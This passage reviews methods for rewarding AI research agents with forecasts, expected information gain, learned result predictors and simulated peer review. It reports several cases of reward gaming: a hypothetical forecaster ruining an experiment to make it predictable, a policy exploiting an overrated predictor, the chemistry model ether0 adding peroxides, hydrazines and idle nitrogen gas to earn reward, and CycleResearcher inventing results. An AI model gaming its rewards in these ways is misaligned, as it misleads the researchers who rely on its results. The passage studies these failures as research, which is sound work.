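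*FutureWorld* (2026) avoids the first risk by asking about events that haven't happened yet and computing the reward once the outcomes are known. Accuracy on a fixed set of 500 questions generally improved over eight consecutive days of training. The test was short and relied on questions that resolve quickly, whereas an experiment that takes six months would delay the reward by six months.

### Forecasting experimental results

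The results of experiments are often hard to predict, even for specialists. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) collected 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology from papers published after March 2025. Language models predicted between 14% and 26% of the results correctly, and human experts about 20%. But the experts were better at judging which of their predictions to trust. Their predictions were correct about 5% of the time for results they rated as impossible to predict without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time for results they rated as highly predictable. The models' predictions were correct about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave.

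The models in that study, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are about a year old. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 269 changes to machine-learning programs, each with a measured effect. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt in 82% of cases. Its predictions explained about half the variation in the size of the effects, and it consistently underestimated large effects. Success also varied by task, with GPT-6 Astra's predictions explaining 81% of the variation on one task and 2% on another.

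Neither of those studies trained the models to forecast. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that models with only 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on past results, could beat frontier models at predicting which of two research ideas would work better. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use predictions to choose which proposed experiments to run, whereas the reward discussed here goes to the forecaster.

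Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, trained a model, Ibis0, to forecast biological results. Each task states a hypothesis, such as that a particular drug lowers a particular gene's activity in one line of cancer cells. The model receives up to 16 results from related experiments and estimates the probability that a direct test, whose result is withheld, supported the hypothesis. Igoe and colleagues built 96,000 training tasks from published data on drug effects, CRISPR screens and human genetics. Exactly half of the hypotheses in each field were true, and answering 50% every time would give a Brier score of 0.25.

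Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than that. They could tell likely hypotheses from unlikely ones to some extent, but their stated probabilities were generally too low. Igoe and colleagues trained three versions of Ibis0, all with proper scoring rules, and the best reached 0.177. When they trained a version on two of the fields and tested it on the third, its probabilities were still on roughly the right scale, but it had lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. The scale may have held up because the model had learned that half the hypotheses were true, which was so by design in every field. The rest of its skill seems to have come from knowledge of the particular field.

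### Dull questions and self-fulfilling forecasts

In all of this work, someone other than the policy chose the questions. A policy that chose its own could favour questions with predictable answers, as with the powders that rarely react below 300°C. If it correctly gives a 99% chance that the furnace will reach its set temperature, its average Brier score, where lower is better, is about 0.01, while even a correct forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

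A designer can reduce this problem by rewarding only the improvement over a reference forecast. On the furnace question, any competent reference forecaster will also assign 99%, so the policy earns nothing. Ye and colleagues compared their trained policy with the prediction market in a similar way. On a geometric average, the policy gave the true outcome about two thirds of the probability that the market gave it. If a policy were rewarded for this difference, it would look for questions on which the reference forecaster was badly informed. Some would be good research questions, but others would concern obscure facts that nobody had bothered to look up.

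A forecaster can also be accurate without having an explanation. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from the intervals between earlier ones, without knowing why eclipses happen. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores explanations too. It has ten simulated worlds, based on scientific models of things like animal growth and the spread of a disease. In each world, an agent ran ten experiments and then wrote a short explanation of what it had found. A second model, which had seen none of the experiments, used the explanation to make predictions. It generally predicted less well than the agent that had run the experiments. The explanations helped with animal growth but much less with people's moral judgements.

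A designer could reward the agent according to how much its explanation improves the second model's predictions. Without the length limit on the explanation, the agent could pass on a table of its data. But the reward depends only on the predictions somebody has chosen to test, so it could have undervalued a concept like "gene" when it was new.

A forecaster that can influence the result can also improve its score by making the result more predictable. Suppose a reaction has a 50% chance of working. An agent that forecasts 50% will have an average Brier score of 0.25. If the same agent also runs the reaction, it can forecast failure with 99% confidence and leave out the catalyst. If that raises the chance of failure to 99%, its average score improves to about 0.01. The agent still reported the true chance, as a proper scoring rule encourages, but it earned its reward by ruining the experiment.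 It wouldn't have to plan this, because training would reinforce any careless habit that made results easier to predict.

This could hardly have happened in the studies of past news, because the outcomes were fixed before the model made its forecasts. To prevent it in a laboratory, the designer would have to set the procedure before asking for the forecast and have someone other than the forecaster carry it out.

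### Expected information gain

Rewarding experiments for the uncertainty they remove takes away the incentive to ask dull questions, because an experiment whose result is already certain removes no uncertainty. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a measure of how much uncertainty an experiment can be expected to remove, now called *expected information gain*. It is the current uncertainty about a question minus the average uncertainty that will remain once the result is in.

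Statisticians usually measure uncertainty by entropy, in bits. When all hypotheses are equally likely, the entropy is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the true one if every answer halves the list. Suppose a reaction keeps failing because one of eight bottles of reagent is contaminated, and each bottle is equally likely to be the contaminated one. Halving the list three times reduces eight bottles to one, so the chemist's uncertainty is 3 bits.

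If the chemist mixes samples from four of the bottles and tests the mixture, either result rules out four bottles. This reduces the uncertainty from 3 bits to 2, so the test yields 1 bit. If the chemist tests a single bottle, the test has a one in eight chance of finding the right bottle and removing all 3 bits. Otherwise, seven candidates remain and the uncertainty falls only to 2.81 bits, a gain of 0.19. The expected gain is 1/8 × 3 + 7/8 × 0.19, or about 0.54 bits.

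| Test | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|
| Mix all eight bottles | 0 |
| Test one bottle | 0.54 |
| Mix two bottles | 0.81 |
| Mix four bottles, with a test that gives the wrong answer 10% of the time | 0.53 |
| Mix four bottles, with a reliable test | 1 |

Testing a mixture of all eight bottles is useless because the chemist already knows that it is contaminated. The unreliable test of four bottles is about as informative as the reliable test of one. Three reliable tests that each halve the number of remaining bottles are certain to find the contaminated one, while testing one bottle at a time could take seven tests.

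The designer can calculate this reward without running the experiment. The calculation requires a list of hypotheses, a probability for each, and the chance of each possible result under each hypothesis. In real research, all three may be wrong.

### Teaching models to ask informative questions

BoxingGym's simulated worlds make the calculation possible because each is a program with known probabilities. Gandhi and colleagues compared each experiment an agent chose with the most informative of 100 random ones. GPT-4o, the best of the models they tested in 2025, both chose informative experiments and predicted well in several worlds. Qwen-32B predicted well in some worlds but chose less informative experiments. Models often did better when they were not told what the world represented. With that background, they sometimes made a strong assumption, such as that a signal faded evenly in all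 directions from the centre, and kept it after the results contradicted it.

*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Google model, Gemma-4-E4B, using expected information gain as the reward. The model played Twenty Questions, in which a player identifies a hidden animal by asking questions, and it reasoned in text before each question. For each question it proposed, GPT-5 estimated how likely the answers "yes", "no" and "maybe" were for each of 200 animals. A program then calculated the expected information gain from these estimates.

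Although it was trained only on animals, the policy identified more animals, plants, celebrities and countries than the untrained model. A version that learned to ask questions without reasoning first did not improve consistently outside animals. Kriz and colleagues trained a separate policy on diseases and tested it in simulated consultations, where it could ask five questions of a patient played by GPT-5. Another copy of GPT-5 read the conversation and made the diagnosis.

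| Simulated consultations | Correct diagnoses, untrained model | Correct diagnoses, trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatology (95 cases) | 90.5% | 94.7% |
| Other specialties not used in training (92 cases) | 84.8% | 90.2% |

This is four more correct diagnoses in dermatology and five more in the other specialties, so chance could explain much of the difference. The improvement across categories of Twenty Questions is better evidence that the policy learned a general skill.

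In this arrangement, the reward depends on GPT-5's estimates, not the policy's own beliefs. If the designer instead rewarded the policy for how much each answer reduced its reported uncertainty, the policy could earn more by claiming to know nothing at the start. Separate estimates prevent this, but Kriz and colleagues used them because a small model's own beliefs are often poor. Their policy did better on most categories than methods that rely on the model's own beliefs.

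Igoe and colleagues tested experiment choice on real biological results. A policy was given a hypothesis and descriptions of 16 related experiments, chose one, and received its recorded result. They compared models that chose directly to a procedure that used Ibis0's probabilities to calculate each experiment's expected information gain. The possible results used in this calculation came either from stored examples or from a second model trained to simulate them.

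| Method of choosing the first experiment | Average information gained (bits) |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.023 |
| Best of the models that simply picked one | 0.062 |
| Expected information gain, with stored results | 0.131 |
| Expected information gain, with simulated results | 0.155 |

When Ibis0 picked an experiment directly, it did no better than the other models. It had learned to forecast accurately, but it still needed the calculation to turn its forecasts into a good choice.

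The comparison is biased towards the procedure, though, because Igoe and colleagues measured the information gained by the change in Ibis0's own beliefs, and the procedure had used Ibis0 to look for results that would change those beliefs. When they instead measured how quickly belief in the correct conclusion grew, the procedure was only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5. The procedure still needed 30 to 40% fewer experiments than random choice.

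### Missing hypotheses, noise and importance

Expected information gain depends on which hypotheses are on the list. Kriz and colleagues showed this by training a policy with a list of only mammals. The question "Is it a mammal?" then earned a reward of about zero, although it is a good question about animals in general. The resulting policy identified fewer non-mammals than the untrained model. It was also worse at identifying mammals than a policy trained on a broad list of the same length, perhaps because that policy had learned to make more kinds of distinctions.

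In the chemist's case, the real cause might be a leak in the reaction vessel. The calculation would rate every test of the bottles as informative, but none would find the leak. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) widens the list by adding two kinds of information: what an experiment would reveal about which family of models is right, and what it would reveal about the numbers within each family. This rewards experiments that test the form of a theory as well as those that measure its constants, though the right family still has to be on the list.

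Calculating the gain one step at a time also undervalues preparation. Calibrating an instrument may provide no evidence about the hypotheses but make the next ten experiments much more informative. Kriz and colleagues therefore tried a reward that included part of the information from later questions. A policy rewarded over two steps did much better than one rewarded over a single step in a test that required first collecting information that was useless by itself. The benefit was smaller in ordinary Twenty Questions.

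Random noise causes a different problem if the designer rewards surprise, meaning results to which the agent gave a low probability. An agent can then earn reward forever by watching coin flips, each of which gives 1 bit of surprise and teaches it nothing. Rewarding expected information gain avoids this if the probabilities used to calculate it are right, because a coin flip gives no information about which bottle is contaminated. But a model that mistakes noise for evidence will overestimate what it learns, and rewarding it for how far its own beliefs moved would reward that mistake. Igoe and colleagues found that one untrained model, Qwen3 answering without reasoning, changed its beliefs about eight times as much as the evidence justified.

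The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued since the early 1990s that a curious agent should earn reward for learning rather than for surprise. In a later version, the agent keeps a record of everything it has observed and uses its model of the world to compress that record, since predictable data take fewer bits to store. The reward is *compression progress*, the number of bits saved when the agent replaces its old model with a better one. The table shows this calculation for three records of 1,000 yes-or-no readings.

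| Source of the readings | Bits needed with the old model | Bits needed with the new model | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A sensor that always reads "yes", as the agent already knows | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A reaction that works 90% of the time, which the agent first took to be 50% | 1,000 | 469 | 531 |

The agent gets no reward for the coin, because no model can compress its results, and none for the sensor, because there is nothing left to learn from it. It gets a reward for the reaction once, when it discovers the pattern. Nobody has to list hypotheses in advance, because the agent is rewarded for any model that shortens the record.

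The saving has to account for the length of the new model's description. Otherwise the agent could store all 1,000 coin flips inside its model and appear to have compressed them completely. This is a serious problem for a language model with billions of weights, which can memorise a lot of noise. A designer could instead test whether the new model also compresses fresh readings from the same source, but that requires more experiments.

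Neither compression progress nor expected information gain measures how important a discovery is. One bit of information about which bottle is contaminated earns as much reward as one bit about whether a drug works, and an agent using compression progress could keep being rewarded for learning when the laboratory is cleaned. Cost is easier to include, because a designer could divide the expected information gain by the price of the experiment. Igoe and colleagues assumed that every experiment costs the same.

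*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) combines the information reward with a second reward for identifying the hidden object in as few questions as possible. The information reward scores each question, and the second reward keeps the policy working towards the answer. In Twenty Questions, the designer knows the answer and knows that the goal is to find it. In research, someone first has to decide which questions are worth the effort, and they can't decide that from a reward measured in bits.

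## Models that predict experimental results in place of running them

Even after a designer has chosen a question and a measure of success, reinforcement learning needs a result for every proposal. Lin and colleagues estimate that a training run with 100 updates, which needs 25,600 experiments, would cost more than $16 million. Each experiment takes about 45 hours on a high-end chip, so the run would take 1,152,000 chip-hours, or 48 days for a company with 1,000 chips.

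A laboratory can't expand so easily. Rock-Torcivia reports in *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (2026) that the New York company Radical AI can make and characterise more than 25 alloys a day. At 25 a day, 25,600 alloys would take 1,024 days, with about ten days between policy updates. A reward based on strength might take longer, because the company has only partly automated its tensile tests, in which a machine pulls on a sample.

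Si and colleagues limited each experiment to 25 minutes to keep the cost down. Another option is to run a few experiments and score the other proposals with a *research world model*, which predicts the result of a proposed experiment without running it.

### How well language models rank untried experiments

The research world model that Wang and colleagues studied is a language model with frozen weights, by default Claude Opus 5. It receives a description of the research task, the reference recipe with its measured performance, the proposed change, and optionally records of earlier experiments. It predicts how much the change would improve on the reference, without using tools or searching the web.

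Wang and colleagues used 2,653 records of real experiments in nine research environments, which ranged from training language models to making them run faster. The experiments took 171,862 chip-hours. The main measure was *rank correlation*, which is 1 if the predicted order of the results matches the real order and about 0 if the predictions are random.

| Records the model could read | Average rank correlation |
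|---|---|
| Five varied environments: none | 0.51 |
| Five varied environments: records from the same environment | 0.77 |
| Five pre-training environments: none | 0.63 |
| Five pre-training environments: records from the other four | 0.73 |

The records mattered more than the choice of model. Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models in one environment, and the worst model with records (0.64) ranked the changes slightly better than the best model without them (0.62). Letting Claude Opus 5 reason for longer without records raised its score only from 0.61 to 0.65, but it scored 0.89 with records and the least reasoning.

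Records can also mislead a predictor that ignores the setting. One proposed change used a variant of Muon, an algorithm for updating a model's weights, in NanoChat, an open-source recipe for small chatbots. The score was *bits per byte*, the number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, where lower is better. Similar changes had mostly helped in other environments, so a simple statistical method that looks up the most similar past changes predicted an improvement of 0.018. But NanoChat already used Muon, and the variant made the score worse by 0.036. The language model, without any records, predicted that the score would worsen by 0.035.

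Predictions like these are useful even without reinforcement learning. When the budget allowed only 3 of 16 candidate experiments, using records from the same environment reduced the gain lost from missing the best candidate by an average of 58%. Scoring all 16 cost about $6, compared with about $127 to run one typical experiment.

### Training a policy on predicted gains

Lin and colleagues went further and used predictions as the reward, in a method called LM2LM. Their policy, Qwen3.8-27B, reads a task and the results of some earlier experiments and proposes a change to a training recipe. The predictor, GPT-6 Sol, has frozen weights and starts with 100 records of real experiments in its context. It predicts how much each proposal will reduce the trained model's prediction error. A third model, GPT-6 Astra, turns proposals into working code.

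For a predicted gain ĝ, the basic reward is

r = ĝ / τ, limited to the range from −6 to 6.

The scale τ reflects how much results on that task normally differ. It is the larger of the spread among repeated runs of the unchanged recipe and the spread of recent predictions. If τ is 0.004, a predicted gain of 0.010 gets a reward of 2.5, and a predicted gain of 0.040 gets 6 rather than 10 because the reward is limited to 6. Dividing by τ stops tasks with large differences from dominating training, and the limit stops extreme predictions from doing so.

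A proposal that GPT-6 Astra can't implement gets −6. A proposal that repeats an earlier one normally scores 1 less than the worst new proposal in its group. New proposals get a small bonus if few others in the group take the same approach. The bonus is meant to keep the policy exploring, unlike that of Si and colleagues, which ended up proposing little besides two simple changes. The training algorithm then subtracts the group's average score from each score to get the advantages, without dividing by the standard deviation.

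The danger is overoptimisation, and Lin and colleagues describe it by splitting the real reward into two parts:

average real reward = average predicted reward + average of (real − predicted).

The real reward is the measured gain, scaled and limited in the same way as the prediction. The last term is the predictor's bias, and training provides no information about it. Suppose the average predicted reward is 1.0 and the bias is −0.2, so the real reward is 0.8. If training raises the predicted reward to 3.0 but the bias changes to −2.5, the real reward falls to 0.5.

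To limit the bias, Lin and colleagues paused training after 16, 40 and 64 of its 96 steps. At each pause, they ran 31 to 38 of the policy's current proposals that the predictor rated highly, and added the measured results to the predictor's context. The predictor's weights never changed. Training is about to make high-rated proposals more common, so errors in their ratings harm training the most.

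The method used 200 real experiments, 100 at the start and 100 during the pauses, to provide rewards for about 24,600 proposals. The experiments cost about $39,000, the predictions less than $900, and the chips for the reinforcement learning about $16,000. Running all the proposals would have cost about $4.8 million at the 14 chip-hours these experiments averaged. That is a fairer comparison than the $16 million figure, which is based on 45 chip-hours per experiment.

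### Gains in real experiments

Lin and colleagues tested the policy on ten tasks held out of training. The tasks involved models with 115 to 486 million parameters. Some were ordinary language models, which write from left to right, and others were diffusion models, which fill in missing words in a flexible order. The test covered 78 research situations with four proposals each, and this time the researchers ran every proposal.

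| Source of the proposals | Average gain, ordinary models (thousandths of a bit per byte) | Proposals that made ordinary models worse | Average gain, diffusion models (hundredths of a nat per word fragment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.94 | 70.4% | −4.18 |
| The same, with 300 records in context | 4.04 | 40.8% | 4.03 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.51 | 52.5% | 1.98 |
| GPT-6 Sol, with 300 records in context | 6.15 | 29.6% | 4.94 |
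| Trained policy | 17.06 | 39.2% | 7.10 |

A nat, like a bit, is a unit of information. The gain of 17.06 amounts to a 1.28% reduction in the models' prediction error, compared with 0.47% for GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol also supplied the rewards, so the smaller policy learned to make better proposals than its grader. Judging a proposal seems easier than coming up with one, at least for a model that can refer to real results.

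The average makes the policy look more consistent than it was. Qwen3 models account for only 12 of the 60 situations with ordinary models but about 79% of the total gain. Without them, the policy averages 4.42 and GPT-6 Sol 3.09. The policy beat GPT-6 Sol in 57% of the situations with ordinary models and 83% of those with diffusion models. On NanoChat, its proposals made the models slightly worse on average. The policy seems to have learned to find large improvements where they were available, which is valuable in research.

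The large gain on Qwen3 did not depend on data from experiments with that model family. In a separate run, Lin and colleagues removed every Qwen3 record from the training data and from the predictor's context. The policy still gained 53.72 on Qwen3 models, compared with 21.63 for the best alternative.

### How the predictor fails without new experiments

Lin and colleagues also trained a policy against a predictor that kept its original 100 records throughout. They extended both training runs to 128 steps and measured *pairwise accuracy*, which is how often the predictor identified the better of two proposals for the same situation. Random guessing would score 50%.

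The pairwise accuracy of the predictor with fixed records fell from 0.72 after 16 steps to 0.37 after 128 steps, which is worse than random guessing. The predictor that received new results still had an accuracy of 0.61 after 128 steps. With fixed records, the share of rewarded proposals that were worse than their group's average rose from 18% to 55%.

A predictor can do worse than chance in this way without changing, because training makes the proposals it overrates more common. To rule out other differences between the two policies, Lin and colleagues took one set of proposals from the end of training and scored it twice. The predictor got 44% of the pairs right with its original records and 61% with the updated ones.

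For example, one change to NanoChat altered how much text the model processes before each update of its weights. The original records contained no test of this change. The predictor gave it rewards between 0.7 and 1.25, but its reward in real experiments on the test tasks was about −1.46. With the fixed predictor, the change grew from about 30% of the policy's NanoChat proposals in training to 79% by step 64, despite the bonus for variety.

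In the run with updates, the first pause included seven experiments with this change, and five of them made the model worse. The predictor then rated the change at −1.66, close to its real value. The policy was slow to respond, and the share of NanoChat proposals with this change peaked at 45% at step 24 before falling to 8% by step 64. After 96 steps, the policy trained with the fixed predictor made models worse by an average of 0.0108 bits per byte on the NanoChat test tasks, compared with 0.0019 for the policy trained with updates.

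### Which experiments to run

The choice of experiments appears to matter as well as their number. When Lin and colleagues ran randomly chosen proposals during the pauses instead of high-rated ones, the average gain on ordinary models was 10.84 rather than 17.06. In that run, none of the experiments in the first pause tested the harmful NanoChat change. The second pause, after step 40, corrected the predictor, but the policy was again slow to respond, and the change reached 80% of its NanoChat proposals at step 48.

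But most of the gap between 10.84 and 17.06 has a different cause. The random batch included a change to how models in the OLMo family combine information from different words, which happened to work well on one training task. The predictor then recommended the change for other OLMo tasks, where it mostly did harm. It appeared in 53% of the policy's proposals on the OLMo test tasks, and the average gain on those tasks fell from 7.39 to −6.37. That drop is large enough to explain the whole gap, and random selection did slightly better on the other families taken together. The comparison therefore depends heavily on one misleading record, and a high-rated batch could contain one too.

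A simpler alternative is to give the predictor 100 additional records at the start and none later. This led to an average gain of 14.76, most of the benefit for the same number of experiments, although the policy trained with later updates did better in 70% of the situations.

Lin and colleagues also describe WMRL, a method developed at the same time, which rescales the predictions at every training step to fit real results. If the rescaling preserves the order of the predictions, it can correct their size but not their ranking, and wrong rankings were the more serious problem with the fixed predictor.

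The study has several other limits. It tested single proposals, whereas a research campaign involves building on earlier results and sometimes abandoning an idea. The policy could change only settings on a list the researchers had prepared, though it could combine them and suggest new variants of some. The models were small, and a recipe that helps a model with 200 million parameters may not help one a thousand times larger. Even with updates, about 30 to 36% of the proposals that training reinforced were worse than their group's average.

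### A model of cells as the verifier

Language models have probably learned more about training language models than about most of biology. Sehwag and colleagues found that these models correctly predicted at most about a quarter of results in the natural sciences. Developers in these fields have often used specialised predictors instead.

In *rbio1*, Istrate, Milletari and colleagues trained a small language model, rBio, with rewards from a model of cells. A typical question is whether reducing the activity of gene A in a given cell line changes the activity of gene B. If a biologist has done the experiment, the reward can be 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. Otherwise, the model of cells acts as a *soft verifier*, and the reward is the probability it assigns to rBio's answer. If it assigns "yes" a probability of 80%, answering "yes" earns 0.8 and answering "no" earns 0.2.

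The training algorithm may discard much of this extra information, because it divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts answer "yes", two answer "no", and all four earn the same additional rewards, for instance for using the right format, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the verifier's probability for "yes" is 51% or 99%. A near-guess by the verifier then counts as much as a confident prediction. Small differences in the additional rewards can change this.

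In the main tests, the model of cells was a neural network with only two layers. It learned from real experiments on three cell lines and predicted the results for a fourth. A policy rewarded with those predictions did about as well on the fourth line as policies trained on real results. This saves experiments on new cell lines, but training the network still requires real experiments.

The next table comes from a broader comparison across all four lines. Balanced accuracy averages the share of real effects the policy found and the share of non-effects it correctly dismissed. Guessing gives about 50%.

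| Source of the rewards | Real effects found | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.9% | 48.5% | 52.2% |
| Predictions, all training data | 80.7% | 9.8% | 85.5% |
| Experiments, all training data | 82.7% | 6.1% | 88.3% |
| Predictions, one fifth of the data | 69.0% | 10.6% | 79.2% |
| Experiments, one fifth of the data | 74.1% | 13.4% | 80.4% |
| A mixture of both, one fifth of the data | 73.7% | 8.7% | 82.5% |

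With all the data, real experiments were clearly better, mainly because they led to fewer false alarms. With a fifth of the data, the two sources were about equal and the mixture was slightly ahead. The mixture's lead grew to over three points when Istrate and colleagues prompted the models to reason step by step during the test. The comparison does not include the network that supplied the predictions, so it does not show whether the language model learned anything that the network could not already predict.

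Overoptimisation is less of a risk here than in LM2LM. The policy answers "yes" or "no" to questions it didn't choose, so it can't search for unusual proposals that the verifier overrates, but it can still learn the verifier's mistakes. Biohub's *Reasoning with cells*, which describes a version of rBio trained with the model TranscriptFormer, acknowledges that soft rewards could produce an inaccurate model. Biohub checked for this by comparing rBio with general language models, and rBio did better. But a policy could outperform those models and still have learned errors from its verifier.

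Later work has examined both the verifiers and the training. *VCWorld* argues that models of cells generalise poorly because of low data quality, gaps in coverage and batch effects, which are non-biological differences between rounds of an experiment. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) found that training on worked examples improved performance on familiar kinds of questions but reduced it on unfamiliar ones. Reinforcement learning recovered the loss if the model had first learned enough biological language. This is a reason to use rewards in biology, but not necessarily rewards based on predicted results. *CellDuality* proposes a self-supervised reward because most biological answers can't be checked.

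### How a chemistry policy exploited its rewards

A policy that designs molecules has far more freedom than one that answers "yes" or "no". *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes ether0, a 24-billion-parameter language model trained on 640,730 chemistry problems. Ordinary programs could grade many of its answers, for example by checking that a molecule had the required number of atoms of each element.

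Two kinds of task relied on predictions. In one, the policy had to change a molecule to make it more or less soluble in water, and a neural network estimated the new solubility. In the other, the policy had to propose a reaction that would make a given molecule from ingredients that chemists can buy. Another neural network, the Molecular Transformer, predicted the reaction's product, and the policy was rewarded if the prediction matched the target.

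The Molecular Transformer makes many mistakes. On a separate test of predicting reaction products, it was right 64.1% of the time, while ether0 reached 70% after 46,000 training examples. The Molecular Transformer was probably more accurate as a verifier, because Narayanan and colleagues had built those target molecules from well-established types of reaction. Still, a policy rewarded by a weaker predictor will sometimes lose reward for a correct answer.

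During development, the policy found ways to earn rewards with molecules that chemists would not want. To reach a required number of oxygen atoms, it inserted peroxides, groups with two linked oxygen atoms that often make a molecule unstable. To make molecules more soluble, it added hydrazines, which contain two linked nitrogen atoms and are often toxic. Hydrazine groups can increase solubility, so the predictor may have been right, but the reward did not account for whether the molecule was stable, safe or useful. A perfect predictor would not have prevented the peroxides, because that reward used an exact count of atoms, not a prediction.

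The policy later found other exploits, according to Latent Space's account of an interview with Andrew White, one of the project's leaders. It added nitrogen gas, which chemists can buy, to reactions in which the gas took no part. It then used simple acid–base chemistry to move a single atom. White's team responded by building a large catalogue of purchasable compounds.

Narayanan and colleagues tried to prevent strange molecules with handwritten rules, machine-learning models and a standard score for how drug-like a molecule is, but the policy still produced strange molecules that got past all of these. Comparing its proposals with known chemistry worked better. They took molecules that chemists had already made, broke them into rings and small groups of neighbouring atoms, and stored the pieces. A proposed molecule passed only if all of its pieces were in the collection.

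Even then, the policy's answers contained too many nitro groups, which are common in chemistry but usually undesirable in drugs. Narayanan and colleagues removed such answers from most of the examples used to train the final model. In the last 50 of its 434 reinforcement learning steps, they also gave a bonus to correct answers without these or other unwanted groups.

Because of the comparison with known pieces, a molecule with a new kind of ring earns no reward, even if a chemist could make it and it would be useful. For properties such as smell and toxicity, Narayanan and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with answers from real measurements instead of a predictor. The policy then has no predictor to exploit, but it can only choose among molecules that somebody has already tested.

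### When a predictor can be trusted

A predictor is most reliable on experiments similar to those in its data, and even there it ranks results better than it estimates their size. The next table shows in more detail how Wang and colleagues' model did when its records came only from other environments, with average error given in thousandths of a bit per byte.

| Environment | Rank correlation, no records | Rank correlation, records from elsewhere | Average error, no records | Average error, records from elsewhere |
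|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3, 100 million parameters | 0.69 | 0.83 | 11.1 | 9.3 |
| OLMo3, 190 million parameters | 0.72 | 0.78 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 9.2 | 7.8 |
| Marin | 0.42 | 0.50 | 9.4 | 8.2 |
| NanoChat | 0.57 | 0.71 | 27.9 | 27.0 |

The ranking improved in all five environments, although chance could explain the improvement for Marin and the larger OLMo3 model. The average error hardly changed in most of them. It remained well above the variation between repeated runs of the same recipe, which had standard deviations between 3.4 and 5.7.

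Group-relative training can tolerate some of this error, because subtracting the group's average score removes any mistake that all the proposals in the group share. But a correct ranking doesn't show whether an alloy is strong enough for a turbine blade, so somebody has to measure the alloy to find out.

Keeping a policy near its predictor's data conflicts with the purpose of research, because a policy that finds something new will usually move away from the experiments the predictor has seen. The designer therefore needs to run new experiments on the proposals the policy has begun to favour. On LM2LM's schedule, a laboratory making 25 alloys a day would need 8 days to run the 200 experiments, instead of 1,024 days to run all 25,600. This assumes that someone can build a predictor for alloys as good as the one Lin and colleagues had for language models, which none of these studies has shown.

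Before adding a surprising success to the predictor's records, a designer could also try the same change in two or three different settings. Repeating an experiment in the same setting protects against measurement noise, but the OLMo change that misled the predictor had improved its training task by 1.43%, probably too much to be noise. The predictor's mistake was to expect the same benefit on other tasks.

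A designer can also use each batch of experiments to test the predictor before updating it. If the batch includes some lower-rated proposals, the designer can compare the predicted order with the measured one. A pairwise accuracy close to 0.5 means the rewards have become little better than random, and training should stop until the predictor has more data.

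## Models of peer review as a reward

The predictors in the previous section estimate something a laboratory could measure, such as a model's prediction error or a gene's response. No instrument can measure whether a research question was worth asking or whether a paper explains its result clearly. Scientists rely on peer review for those judgements, in which other researchers read a paper, score it and advise a journal or conference whether to accept it. Some developers train a model to imitate reviewers' judgements and use its scores as the reward.

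### Past reviews

ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews, which makes them convenient training data. *CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) collected 4,991 papers from ICLR 2024 with more than 16,000 reviewer comments, and used most of them to train CycleReviewer, a language model that reads a paper and writes several reviews, from the harshest to the most favourable. Each review scores the paper from 1 to 10, and the paper's final score is the average.

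To test CycleReviewer, Weng and colleagues compared its score for each paper with the average score from all but one of the paper's human reviewers. CycleReviewer was off by 0.92 points on average, and individual human reviewers were off by 1.16. Some of this advantage comes from averaging several simulated opinions, which avoids the extreme scores that a single person sometimes gives. CycleReviewer matched the conference's decision to accept or reject in 74% of cases, about the same as individual reviewers (75%).

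The policy, CycleResearcher, first learned to write papers by imitating about 12,700 accepted ones. It then wrote three papers from each of many reference lists, and CycleReviewer scored them. Training made the highest-scoring paper of each three more probable and the lowest-scoring less probable. Nobody ran experiments during this training, to save time, so the policy made up its results.

| Papers | Score from CycleReviewer | Score from human reviewers |
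|---|---|---|
| CycleResearcher without the reward training | 5.12 | – |
| CycleResearcher | 5.36 | – |
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 attempts | 7.02 | 4.8 |
| Recent preprints by people | 5.24 | – |
| All submissions to ICLR 2024 | – | 5.5 |
| Accepted conference papers | 5.69 | 6.4 |

The reward training added 0.24 points, as measured by CycleReviewer, the model that supplied the reward. Picking the best of 100 attempts added much more, raising the score to 7.02, far above that of accepted papers. But three human experts scored ten papers picked this way below the average ICLR submission. Weng and colleagues had told the experts to look for flaws, which may have made them stricter than ICLR's reviewers. Even so, much of the rise probably came from picking papers that CycleReviewer overrated, since the highest of 100 noisy scores is usually too high.

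Developers now also train reviewer models by reinforcement learning. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) describes a system that rewards criticism, relevance and useful suggestions, because AI-written reviews tend to be shallow. *ProReviewer* (2026) includes a reward for matching human scores on a ten-point scale. To calculate it, the gap between the model's score and the human average is divided by 9 and subtracted from 1. A model that gave every paper 5.5 would earn at least 0.72 whenever the human average lay between 3 and 8, so a high score-matching reward doesn't show that the model can tell good papers from bad ones. Other parts of the reward depend on the review's depth and how closely it engages with the paper, but another language model judges those.

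### Citations

Citations record how other scientists responded to a paper after it came out. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 720,341 examples, each pairing two papers from the same field and period, one with many more citations than the other. They trained a model, Scientific Judge, to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts, with a reward of 1 for a correct choice.

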